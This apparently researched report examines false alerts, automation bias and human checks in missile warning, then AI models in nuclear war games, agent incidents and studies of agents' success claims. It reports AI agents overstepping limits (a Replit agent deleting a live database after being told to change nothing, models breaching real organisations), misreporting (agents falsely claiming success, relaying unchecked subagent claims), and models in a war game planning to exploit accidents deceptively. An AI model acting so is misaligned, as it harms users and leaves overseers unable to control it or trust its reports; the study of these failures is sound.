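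Unnamed sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired all three missiles. According to the version relayed by Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), Kuwaiti forces were on full alert because of Iranian drone attacks and declared the jets hostile as soon as they appeared on radar. It was about seven in the morning in Kuwait, so the pilot might have been able to identify the jets by eye, depending on the distance. If the account is accurate, he may have had an independent way to check the alert and still made the same mistake three times, probably because the radar controllers had already told him the jets were hostile.

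Another American jet, an F-16, went down near Iran on 4 December 2026. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reported the next day that another American fighter had probably hit it. A report that early may be wrong about the cause.

### Whether a second source and enough time would have helped

A plausible rule is that human confirmation helps only when the person has an independent source and enough time to use it. The older inquiries and the Gettysburg investigation are detailed enough to test this rule.

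| Case | Evidence that contradicted the alert | What happened to it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The aircraft's path over the next moments | The crew fired before it could change the classification | About a minute to decide |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The climb, recorded by two ships | One crew misreported it and the other captain kept it to himself | 3 minutes 40 seconds to decide |
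| Flight 752, 2020 | Civilian radar data at a military centre | It apparently never reached the operator | Under 30 seconds from detection to the attempted call |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Information on board and a radio call from the air | The crew misjudged the first, and nobody acted on the second in time | About a minute for both shots |

The Tornado shootdown fits the rule well. Asking for human approval added little because the operators could not see the wider air picture and their IFF check had failed. Flight 752 fits less well. The operator had no independent source, but he could have avoided the mistake by following his orders to hold fire if he got no answer. A person who cannot check an alert can still help by refusing to act on it.

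Iran Air 655 is the clearest failure of the rule. Rogers had correct data aboard his own ship and more time than the Patriot crew. Carlson, the captain of a nearby ship, judged the aircraft correctly, which suggests that there was enough time for a crew that was not also fighting gunboats. An independent source helps only if its reading reaches the person who fires and the crew has not already decided what that reading means.

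The rule can fail in the other direction too. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov judged a Soviet missile warning false before any radar could check it. He believed that no real attack would start with just five missiles, and supporters of the rule could count that belief as an independent source. But if background knowledge counts, every correct judgement has an independent source, and the rule no longer predicts anything.

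Extra minutes helped less than the rule suggests. Rogers had about as long to assess one aircraft as the whole American command system had in the 1981 Pentagon study of a submarine attack. A president facing land-based missiles might have a few more minutes, but the warning would come from officers who had already judged it credible, much as Rogers's came from his crew.

### Shots that nobody took

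All of these cases come from shootdowns or near misses, and an operator who correctly holds fire rarely prompts an inquiry. Suppose one battery receives a thousand false alerts, and its crew reject 999 and fire on one. Another battery receives a single false alert, and its crew fire. Each crew shoots down one aircraft, and the two inquiry reports could look very similar. Estimating how often human confirmation works would require a count of the false alerts that crews rejected.

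Human judgement did not prevent the shootdown in all of the few known near misses. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American drone by mistake, and the missiles missed because of a technical fault with the ship's radar, according to Business Insider. The third F/A-18 that the Gettysburg targeted may be a better example of human judgement working, if someone in the crew recognised the mistake. That case became public only because the ship had already fired at two other F/A-18s.

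## Experiments on people asked to judge an alert

Nobody investigates the false alerts that crews reject, but researchers can count them in an experiment. Psychologists have given volunteers false alerts, recorded how many people acted on them, and tested whether training, a partner or having to justify a decision made any difference. Other researchers have asked people to choose a nuclear response as if they were president. Their studies are closer in subject to nuclear warning, but provide less evidence of how well people judge alerts, because participants either received no warning or had no way to check whether it was true.

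### A fire message with nothing to support it

The classic experiment on automation bias is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students did a simulated flying task on a computer, which included watching a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that prompted them when a gauge needed a response. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

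Correct gauge readings were available to the students throughout. When a gauge showed a problem but the aid gave no prompt, students with the aid responded only 59% of the time, while students without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves, responded 97% of the time. Psychologists call a missed response of this kind an error of omission. Following the aid when the gauges contradict it is an error of commission, and students did this 65% of the time.

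In missile warning, an error of omission would be missing an attack that the computers had also missed, and an error of commission would be approving a response to a false alarm. We can use the students' rate of commission errors to estimate how much a human check helps. In the earlier example of a warning system that faces one attack in a million hours, a single alert raised the probability of an attack to about 0.1%. Suppose an officer then approves 99% of true alerts and, like the students, 65% of false ones. The officer's approval multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5, whereas a second independent sensor multiplied them by 990. The approval therefore raises the probability of an attack only to 0.15%.

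A refusal from the same officer would be much more informative. It would divide the odds of an attack by 35, because this officer rejects 35% of false alerts and only 1% of true ones. An officer who approved everything would add no information, however senior or well trained. Nobody knows the equivalent percentages for nuclear crews, and results from a flying game can't establish them.

Professional pilots did no better than the students at rejecting a doubtful alert. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator and showed them a message reporting an engine fire, which no other instrument supported. The pilots said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not establish that there was a fire, yet every pilot who received it shut the engine down.

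Some of the pilots may have acted sensibly. An airliner can fly with one engine off, but an engine fire can destroy it, so little evidence of fire is needed to justify shutting an engine down. That doesn't explain why about two-thirds of the pilots later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. An inquiry that relied on their testimony would have concluded that they had checked the alert. The crew of the Vincennes, who sincerely reported a descending aircraft, may have made a similar error.

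### Accountability, partners and experience

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then looked for conditions that made people check. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), they told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors than students who did not expect to be questioned about either. Similar pressure made no significant difference to the airline pilots, perhaps because they already work under scrutiny every day. Pilots who already felt personally accountable did double-check more often, but this may only mean that careful people feel accountable.

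In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the same psychologists and a colleague found that pairs of students were just as likely as students working alone to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. Nuclear forces commonly require two people to carry out a launch order, which protects well against one person acting alone. But if both people read the same screen and it is wrong, they have the same false information. In this study, training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events.

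Automation bias varies with people's experience of AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

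Horowitz and Kahn did not assign participants their level of experience with AI, and people who seek out AI may differ in other ways from people who avoid it. The curve therefore does not prove that more training would remove the bias. They did control how they described the adviser, which affected how readily people accepted its suggestions. This matters for warning centres, which attach a confidence level to the assessments they send upwards.

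A trial with doctors suggests that a short course in using AI is not enough to prevent mistakes when its advice is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for doctors who received unaltered advice.

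If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the doctors' scores on those cases fell by more than 20 points. But the comparison group had useful advice on every case, so part of the gap may reflect the lack of good advice on those three cases rather than the effect of bad advice. A third group with no AI advice would have separated these effects. The doctors also had more time (75 minutes) and more knowledge of their own for judging the advice than a duty officer has when a screen shows missiles.

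### A president with under thirteen minutes

The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation of a president facing a missile warning. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's authorisation codes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021.

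Borger (2021) tried the simulation as a reporter and described it in *15 minutes to save the world*. A siren sounds in the Oval Office and a military aide leads the president to an underground room. A voice reports, with high confidence, that 299 Russian missiles are heading for the United States, probably for its missile silos, and that an estimated 2 million Americans will die. A general points to a countdown clock, which showed 12 minutes 44 seconds when Borger noticed it. He warns that the country will lose all its land-based missiles if the president has not decided by the time the clock reaches zero.

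The aide then lays out three options:

- a limited strike on Russian missile silos and major submarine and bomber bases, killing 5 to 15 million people
- a larger strike on Russian forces, killing 10 to 25 million
- a strike that also hits war industries and the Russian leadership, killing 30 to 45 million

None of the three sheets offered waiting as an option. Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning, and his aides said nobody could be sure. The national security adviser remembered a recent briefing about an attempted attack on the warning network. Borger rejected all three options and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining weapons only after the first warheads had landed and confirmed the attack. He later wondered about phoning Vladimir Putin, but in the simulation he would have been told that Putin was unavailable.

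Participants could therefore doubt the warning, but they couldn't resolve the doubt before the deadline. The simulation is thus a realistic test of launch on warning, but a poor test of whether people check alerts when checking would help. Weiner told Borger that participants felt uncertain and wished they knew more, but also felt pressure to decide. She thought "some people pick an option just because they want to be over". Her remarks show that participants had doubts, but not how many asked a question about the warning, as Borger did.

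The share of participants who retaliated is also uncertain. Press accounts say that 90% of the 79 participants chose to retaliate, which would be 71 people. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles introduces an interview with Weiner by saying that two-thirds launched, even when they had been warned of a possible false alarm, which would be 53 of 79. Kütt's comment in December 2021 that "only very few decided not to respond" fits the higher figure better, but the researchers were still collecting data that month.

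The two figures may count different things. Borger ordered retaliation but did not launch on the warning, so he would count among people who retaliated but not among those who launched before the clock ran out. The figures may also cover different groups, since Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations. Until someone reconciles them, neither figure should be used to estimate how often people would launch on a false alarm. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards, with release set for December 2025. A researcher could use these to reconcile the two figures, and to count who questioned the warning and whether those people chose differently.

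Weiner and Kütt conclude that their results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally during an incoming attack. Choosing an option to make the experience stop is plainly irrational. Retaliation is harder to judge. Launching would keep the missiles from being destroyed in their silos but would not save the 2 million Americans. If a participant took "high confidence" to mean a 90% chance of a real attack, launching at once would make sense only if losing those missiles was at least a ninth as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. Few people would accept that after thinking about it, but the general's briefing told participants about the possible loss of the missiles and left them to work out the harm of a mistaken launch themselves.

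### What is on the list of options

Borger had to come up with the option of waiting himself. In a separate survey experiment, Weiner and several colleagues, including Kütt and the psychologist Paul Slovic, tested how people choose when a list of nuclear options includes not launching. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch when the list included that choice. Some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, also reports that many people chose not to launch when they could see that option, while most chose some form of retaliation when they could not.

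Neither account gives percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear. Weiner argues that people under pressure lack the presence of mind to reject every option on the list. A simpler explanation is that survey respondents assume they have to pick one. A president doesn't have to, so the effect could be smaller in a real crisis, although the participants in virtual reality were also free to refuse and few did.

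Slovic and colleagues recommend printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format as the strike options. Listing "do not launch" has some experimental support. "Pause and verify" is a different choice because it requires a way to verify the warning, and the survey on the no-launch option does not show that people would use it.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, a larger study of how options affect nuclear choices, appeared in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2026. Slovic, former nuclear strike adviser Daniel Post, and three colleagues surveyed 2,957 American adults online. Participants read about a war with Iran that the United States was winning on the ground. They could continue the ground war or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. The scenario contained no missile alert and the choices always included a non-nuclear one, so the study doesn't test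 how people judge a warning or measure the effect of leaving out the option not to launch.

The researchers randomly varied how many Iranian civilians the strike would kill (100,000 or 2 million) and how many American soldiers would die if the war continued (between 100 and 40,000, or an unspecified number). When the projected American losses were unspecified, 13.8% of participants supported the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 14.8% supported the one that would kill 2 million. When the projected losses were 40,000, support was 50% and 35.9%. Even at 100 American deaths, more than a fifth of participants preferred a nuclear strike. In the virtual reality experiment, participants heard an estimate of 2 million American deaths before they saw any options, which may have pushed them towards retaliation.

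Later in the survey, the researchers offered every respondent both strikes and the ground war as options. The table shows how many supported a nuclear strike of either size.

| Choice | People first offered the smaller strike | People first offered the larger strike |
|---|---|---|
| One strike or the ground war | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Both strikes or the ground war | 32.2% | 40.0% |

Overall support rose substantially when the researchers added the smaller strike, but barely changed when they added the larger strike as a decoy. These published figures don't support Scientific American's description of the change as a decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes another one look better. The article attributes the rise to comparison with a worse alternative, and one participant called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

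Part of that rise needs no psychological explanation, because a person can consistently object to killing 2 million civilians and accept killing 100,000. But in the left-hand column, where people were offered the smaller strike without first being offered the larger one, support was only about 32%. By the second question, both groups had the same options, and random assignment had made the groups similar. Their support still differed by about 8 points, apparently because they had seen the options in a different order.

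Comparison may not be the only reason, because most people in the left-hand group had already turned down the smaller strike and would have had to reverse themselves to accept it minutes later. People in the other group had refused only the larger one. Either way, an adviser who opened with the most destructive plan could make the next one easier for a president to accept. The effect was not uniform, since 59 people across the two groups who had first chosen a strike went back to the ground war when they saw both bombs together.

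The study's strongest-looking result is that people who rated it important that 100,000 deaths were better than 2 million were about 46 points more likely to choose the smaller strike. This result deserves more caution because they gave the rating after they had chosen, so some of them may have been justifying a decision they had reached for other reasons. *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons* (Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the kind of thinking people used was related to the choice they had just made.

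Participants also differed greatly before they saw any list. Those with the most punitive views on domestic matters, such as the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those with the least punitive views. If a procedure leaves the decision to one person, the outcome therefore depends heavily on who that person is.

### Why duty officers did better than students

The duty officers of 1979 and 1980 and the students in Skitka's experiment all had a better source of information available than the automated system's alerts. The officers caught the false warnings within minutes, but the students usually followed the false instructions. The difference in training matters, but it doesn't fully explain the results, because the airline pilots were trained too.

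A more likely explanation is that each group had learned to expect something different. The students' aid was usually right, so trusting it usually worked. The American officers had sat through thousands of routine conferences without an attack, so they had good reason to doubt the next alert, and they could quickly check it against the sensors. If this is correct, a warning system with fewer false alarms could leave its operators less prepared to catch those that remain. The Patriot crews of 2003, who had learned to trust their software, fit the same pattern.

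Volunteers in a nuclear scenario have a different reason to believe an alert, because they know that somebody wrote the scenario and can take a narrator's "high confidence" as one of its premises. A participant who launches may be accepting the story rather than misjudging the evidence. Simulated stakes could distort the results in either direction. Real fear might make a president more careful than a volunteer, but Weiner expects people to rely more on mental shortcuts when the stakes are high.

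Recruiting experts solves only part of this problem. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a wargame in which 214 participants from academic, intelligence, military and government backgrounds set the rules for using an AI-enabled weapon in a crisis between the United States and China. The designers deliberately gave the game no best choice, so nobody could score a decision as a mistake. *Wargames as Data* (2023) discusses a three-hour game in which players with nuclear and cyber expertise respond to a crisis. The game includes cyberattacks on nuclear command, but the players face no live opponent, which weakens the consequences of their actions.

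None of these experiments isolated the effect of time, the condition that matters most to the debate over launch on warning. Participants in the Nuclear Biscuit had about twice the six minutes that Blair allowed a president for deliberation, and most still retaliated, but they had nothing to check in the extra time. A direct test would give trained officers the same false warning and either three or fifteen minutes to respond, let half of them request a radar reading, and count how many did.

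## Tests and incidents with AI models that could not see the result

A researcher can replay the same emergency many times with an AI model and change only the information the model receives. Fadurudeen (2026) did this with a weather assistant in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, and the main experiment cost less than five dollars in computing fees.

### A weather assistant without its alerts

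Fadurudeen's assistant runs on Claude, a language model from Anthropic. It normally fetches the current conditions for a place and any official alerts from the US National Weather Service. The model then returns the main concern, a severity rating and a list of things to do. During a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, a version without the alerts reported to its user that none were active, although the service had issued two.

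To find out how common this was, Fadurudeen recorded real alerts over four days in October 2026 and built 117 test cases from them. In 69 cases an alert was active, and in 32 there was none. The other 16 were for places outside the United States, where the service has no coverage. Fadurudeen ran each case through several versions of the assistant. Only some versions received the alerts, and the "neutral" versions had no instructions about what to do when there was no alert.

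| Version of the assistant | Implied calm during an alert | Raised any alarm on a quiet day | Raised a moderate or worse alarm on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts, neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| No alerts, told to admit this | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |

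Without the alerts, the model's answers implied that conditions were calm in 38% of the cases where an official alert was active. They described unremarkable weather or included a statement that there was no immediate threat, though the model never wrote, as it had in Tucson, that no alert existed. Giving it the alerts eliminated the error.

The model received ordinary weather readings and no error message, so it could not tell an alert that nobody had fetched from one that did not exist. Fadurudeen recommends that an assistant distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked". The greenhouse box that reads a broken cable as zero degrees likewise needs to separate a real zero from a missing reading.

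An obvious and easy remedy is to tell the model that it cannot see live alerts and should say so. With that instruction, 12 of 69 responses mentioned the gap, but 31 still implied calm, compared with 26 without the instruction. That difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier pilot with 16 cases had found no false reassurance under this instruction, which on its own would have suggested that the remedy worked.

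### Alarms on quiet days

Even with the alerts, the model was unreliable when there was nothing to report. Under neutral instructions, it raised some alarm in 87.5% of the cases without an alert. Even if it raised an alarm in every dangerous case, an alarm would be only 1.14 times as likely in a dangerous case as in a quiet one (1 ÷ 0.875), so a user would learn almost nothing from it.

All but one of those 28 alarms had the lowest rating, "minor". A user who ignored minor alarms would have had one false alarm in 32 quiet cases, and an alarm could then be up to 32 times as likely on a dangerous day as on a quiet one. Even with minor alarms ignored, the versions without alerts did badly, raising a moderate alarm in nearly half of the quiet cases. They often rated the danger too low during an alert and too high when there was none.

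The full instructions included a sentence telling the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency. When Fadurudeen added only that sentence to the neutral instructions, alarms on quiet days fell from 28 to 10 out of 32. Removing it from the full instructions raised alarms only from zero to one, so something else in those instructions was also preventing them.

An early version of the test set contained ten tsunami warnings, all of which were test messages that the Weather Service had broadcast nationwide. Fadurudeen discovered this because the model correctly described one of them as a test. The assistant's software doesn't check the label that marks a message as a test, so it could still present one to a user as real, as NORAD's screens did with test data in November 1979.

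The study is small and its author did all the labelling. The first round of labelling put the full assistant's rate of false reassurance at 9%, which fell to zero after Fadurudeen wrote stricter categories. Even 9% would be far below 38%, so the main result probably holds. The test covered one model in late October, with no alerts in the most severe category. Short-lived warnings are probably underrepresented, because the recording computer was asleep 77% of the time.

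### Nuclear advice that changes from run to run

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI models on nuclear questions. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios for it, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. For each of those 76, a model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. Eight models answered every question five times, with the options in a new random order each time, which produced about 380,000 responses.

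The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of escalation responses, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Recommendations to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons together made up between 8% of responses, for ERNIE, and 23%, for GLM, both Chinese models. Averaged over all models, this combined rate was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this difference bias, because some states do plan to threaten nuclear use early.

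A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could not tell whether the model would answer differently in another run. DeepSeek was the least consistent model, and 78% of its nuclear answers were to questions it had also answered with a non-nuclear option.

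Asking the same model several times and taking the most common answer would reduce this randomness, but it is a poor substitute for a second sensor because every run uses the same model and the same description of the crisis. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model, giving the same answer all five times on 72% of questions, and it also recommended nuclear attack most often. There was no correct answer to compare it with, so its consistency does not show whether the advice was good.

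The benchmark does not let a model request more information, which may be why a model never requests a second reading in this test. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation responses, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. People also chose differently in the survey by Weiner and her colleagues when the list included not launching.

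In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for written advice in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, including after an American ship had misfired and caused casualties. The models, which are now several generations old, gave advice that differed in substance from run to run.

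### An accident only one side knows about

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built accidental escalation into a game in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced a move, then chose one that could differ from it. The moves ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The program occasionally replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one. It told that model the change was an accident, but told the opponent only which move had actually been made. At least one such accident happened in 86% of the 21 games.

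After an accident, models often looked for a way to use it. Claude wrote that its accidental escalation, "which they don't know was accidental", might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Gemini planned to exploit its new reputation for taking risks. In another game, Claude raised the concern that an accident had revealed its reluctance to escalate deliberately.

The reasoning Payne quotes about these accidents comes from the side that had them, so there is less evidence about how the opponents interpreted them. He concludes that opponents could not tell an accident from a deliberate move. The game's design made this harder, because each model's record of its opponent's behaviour faded over time, except for moves that went far beyond what the opponent had announced. A large accident would count as such a move and stay on the record as a betrayal.

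A model could also make the opposite mistake. GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude repeatedly escalated further than it had announced and took this as a sign that Claude might not be able to control its escalation. Payne thinks Claude did this deliberately.

A surprise escalation is more likely to be an accident if the opponent is usually honest. Suppose accidents change 5% of moves. If the opponent deliberately exceeds its announcement in 3% of its other moves, about 64% of surprise escalations are accidents. If it does so in 60% of its other moves, only about 8% are. Payne found that Claude did so in 3% of its mildest moves and 60% of its most aggressive ones. An opponent that learned to trust Claude early in a game would therefore have mistaken far too many of its later escalations for accidents.

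Two of GPT-5.2's games ended in all-out nuclear war, both by accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, but the program raised both to the maximum. Some of the paper's footnotes still list all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice, which shows how easily an accident can be mistaken for a choice when only the action is recorded.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. Against the other models, it lost all four games with no fixed end and won six of the eight with a deadline. The highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from nuclear posturing to threats of a strategic nuclear strike. Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Each deadline was also a final turn, so the games show what a model did when it was about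 to lose, not what it would do with too few minutes to check an alert.

### The missing test

None of these results shows how often a model would recommend a launch on a missile warning it could not confirm. In Payne's games, the players receive true reports of each other's moves. Jensen and colleagues break their results down by model, country and wording, but not by whether the event in the scenario was certain. Their printed example of an escalation scenario describes an attack that has already destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. They published all their scenarios, so someone could sort them by how certain the event is and compare the answers.

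*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a war game in which two models compete on a small map and cannot see most of each other's forces. In the latest version, a model receives a warning when its opponent launches a nuclear weapon, but only if it can currently see the opponent's missile silo. Only two of the 54 matches used that version, and the warning never appeared.

The game does measure how well models keep track of a world they can only partly see. About 58% of illegal moves came from a wrong picture of the board, such as giving an order to a unit that no longer existed. The models made these mistakes even though the game discarded those orders and reported the failure on the next turn, which is more feedback than many real systems provide. Ricci's sample is small, and the rules changed while he was collecting it.

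### Files moved into a folder that did not exist

Outside war games, AI models increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. In July 2025, a product manager trying out Gemini CLI, Google's agent for working with files and code, asked it to move the contents of a folder into a new one. By his reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful.

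The agent then moved the files one at a time. When the destination folder doesn't exist, Windows gives the file the folder's intended name, so each file got the same name and replaced the one before it.

| Command | What the agent's record contained | What was on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Create the folder | An empty folder | No folder |
| Move the first file | One file in the folder | The first file, under the folder's name |
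| Move the second file | Two files in the folder | The second file under that name; the first is gone |
| Move the last file | Every file in the folder | Only the last file |

The agent believed the folder existed only because it had issued a command to create it. The user pointed out that the agent never read the disk after writing to it. Listing the folder's contents after the first command would have revealed the error before any file was lost. The STPA handbook describes the same failure in aircraft brakes, where a controller treats its last command as carried out. The failure is also related to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues found in models that took their own choices as evidence.

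In the same month, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an application. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes. When questioned, it said it had panicked after its queries came back empty. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but if this one is right, the agent deleted the database because it took the empty results as a sign of damage.

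The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate the databases that agents use for development from those that customers rely on.

The people running an agent can also be wrong about what it can reach. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

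### Claims of success

Both incidents are single cases that became known because the user noticed the loss. Researchers have since measured how often agents report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims with the final state of the database in tasks involving personal apps. Agents designed to signal when they had finished claimed success in 76% of their failures. Some agents read the data, changed nothing and then reported that the task was done.

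False claims were more common on easy tasks, apparently because agents stopped after a brief look. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% across models on the same benchmark, so a figure for AI agents in general is a poor guide to any particular agent.

Records from real use are harder to interpret. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of coding agents. Of the episodes of misbehaviour found in 20,574 sessions, about 23% were inaccurate reports. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Tang and colleagues counted a false report when the developer had objected to it, so the total leaves out false reports that nobody noticed, which are the most dangerous.

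An agent can accept another agent's false report as fact. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* quotes Anthropic's admission that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A subagent is an agent that does part of another agent's work. The user receives a confident summary and may never learn that no one checked the result.

### What a check can catch

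The best evidence that agents can do better comes from a set of 100 tasks in which researchers deliberately made the agent's tools fail. *Failure-Transparent Agents*, by Zhu and colleagues, cited by Fadurudeen, reports that the agents falsely claimed success 22.8% of the time. An instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%, and a structured requirement to support claims with evidence reduced it to 0.8%.

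The instruction worked much better there than the similar one did in the weather study, probably because a failed tool usually leaves some trace, such as an error message, which an agent can report if told to. The weather model received no trace of the alerts it was missing. Fadurudeen mentions this difference but did not test whether it explains the results.

These figures measure whether the agent reported honestly, not whether it avoided harm. An agent that destroyed the files and then said so would count as a success. No study described here tests whether agents do less damage when they check the result after every command, but simple arithmetic suggests that checking should help. If each of 20 commands has a 1% chance of failing unnoticed, the task has an 82% chance of finishing without such a failure. If checks catch nine out of ten of these failures, that chance rises to 98%.

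The check has to examine what actually happened, not the agent's own account of it. A second AI model that reviews the account may also be misled. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, AI judges took long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success. A simple statistical program that looked only at which commands the agent had issued did much better. Given one true and one false claim of success, it would identify the false one about 95% of the time. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* cites Hasan and Biswas, who similarly recommend tying an agent's reports to the record of its commands and to checks of the system's actual state. It adds that a report can be wrong even when the task has succeeded, so checking only the outcome would miss some errors.

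A check after each command would have saved the files in the Gemini case, where the first failure was harmless and later commands did the damage, but not Lemkin's database, which a single command deleted. He recovered the data only because there was a backup and he ignored the agent's claim that the backup could not help.

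## Second sensors, hotlines, delay and rules on human control

A missile warning centre cannot check an alert as quickly as an AI agent can list a folder's contents to see what a command did. Governments and their critics have therefore turned to extra sensors, talks with adversaries, delay and rules about human control. A remedy helps only if it provides new information before the decision, and if the fault that caused the false alert cannot also defeat it.

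### The American rules for missile warning

The most detailed public rules are in Strategic Instruction 534-16, a 111-page document from 2011 by US Strategic Command, which directs the country's nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a censored copy in 2018. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), by the institute's director, explains how the system works. The command may have since replaced the instruction.

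The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a missile launch or a nuclear explosion from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means sending the result to command centres. At each step, reducing missed events increases false ones. The balance can be adjusted, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

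Distinguishing threatening missiles from others depends partly on how planners define a threat. The instruction counts a missile as a threat to North America if it could land within 100 nautical miles of the coast. The false missile of October 1979 would have fallen outside that zone, since its predicted landing point, based on radar data, was 150 miles off Oregon. However, the definition also covers threats to American forces anywhere.

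The main safeguard is dual phenomenology, which calls for both infrared satellites and radar to detect a missile. The instruction grades each system by how much of a threat area it covers, and the best grade, green, starts at 75%. Two green systems that each covered 75% of the same area might overlap on only half of it, and a real missile over the other half would appear on just one of them.

Where both sensors work, radar adds new evidence, because neither a rising moon nor a sunlit cloud fools both. But in Blair's timeline, the radar evidence arrives when the president is already considering the options. The two sensors also can't show what a missile carries. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, by the nuclear researchers Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp, points out that Russia has flown unarmed test missiles from Dombarovsky, a base that also holds nuclear ones. If an unarmed missile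 were launched from there by accident, both sensors would confirm the alert.

The two kinds of sensor have little in common, but their data later pass through shared computers and command centres, where the errors of 1979 and 1980 arose. For regional warning, the instruction also calls for two infrared satellites to watch the same area from different angles. This "stereo" view should help identify reflected sunlight, which usually looks bright from only one direction. A fault in the ground station that processes both satellites' data would still go undetected by this check.

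An attacker could also disable one of the sensors. Montoya and Kemp ask what would happen if a laser blinded the satellites. A strict application of dual phenomenology would then rule out any launch on warning. But officers might read the blinding as the start of an attack, and with radar alone they would have less time to decide.

### Faster warning for troops in the field

The rules are looser for short-range missiles aimed at forces abroad. Because these missiles arrive so quickly, commanders use what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which puts speed ahead of certainty and accepts more false reports. This makes sense because soldiers who take shelter unnecessarily lose only a few minutes. Automatic braking makes sense for Japanese trains because a false alarm there also does little harm.

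The danger is that a quick regional report could affect the assessment of nuclear threats. The regional system is officially separate from the strategic one, but they use the same satellites and some of the same ground stations. Under the instruction, putting a missile in the wrong category counts as a reporting error, because the category also prompts action at the strategic level.

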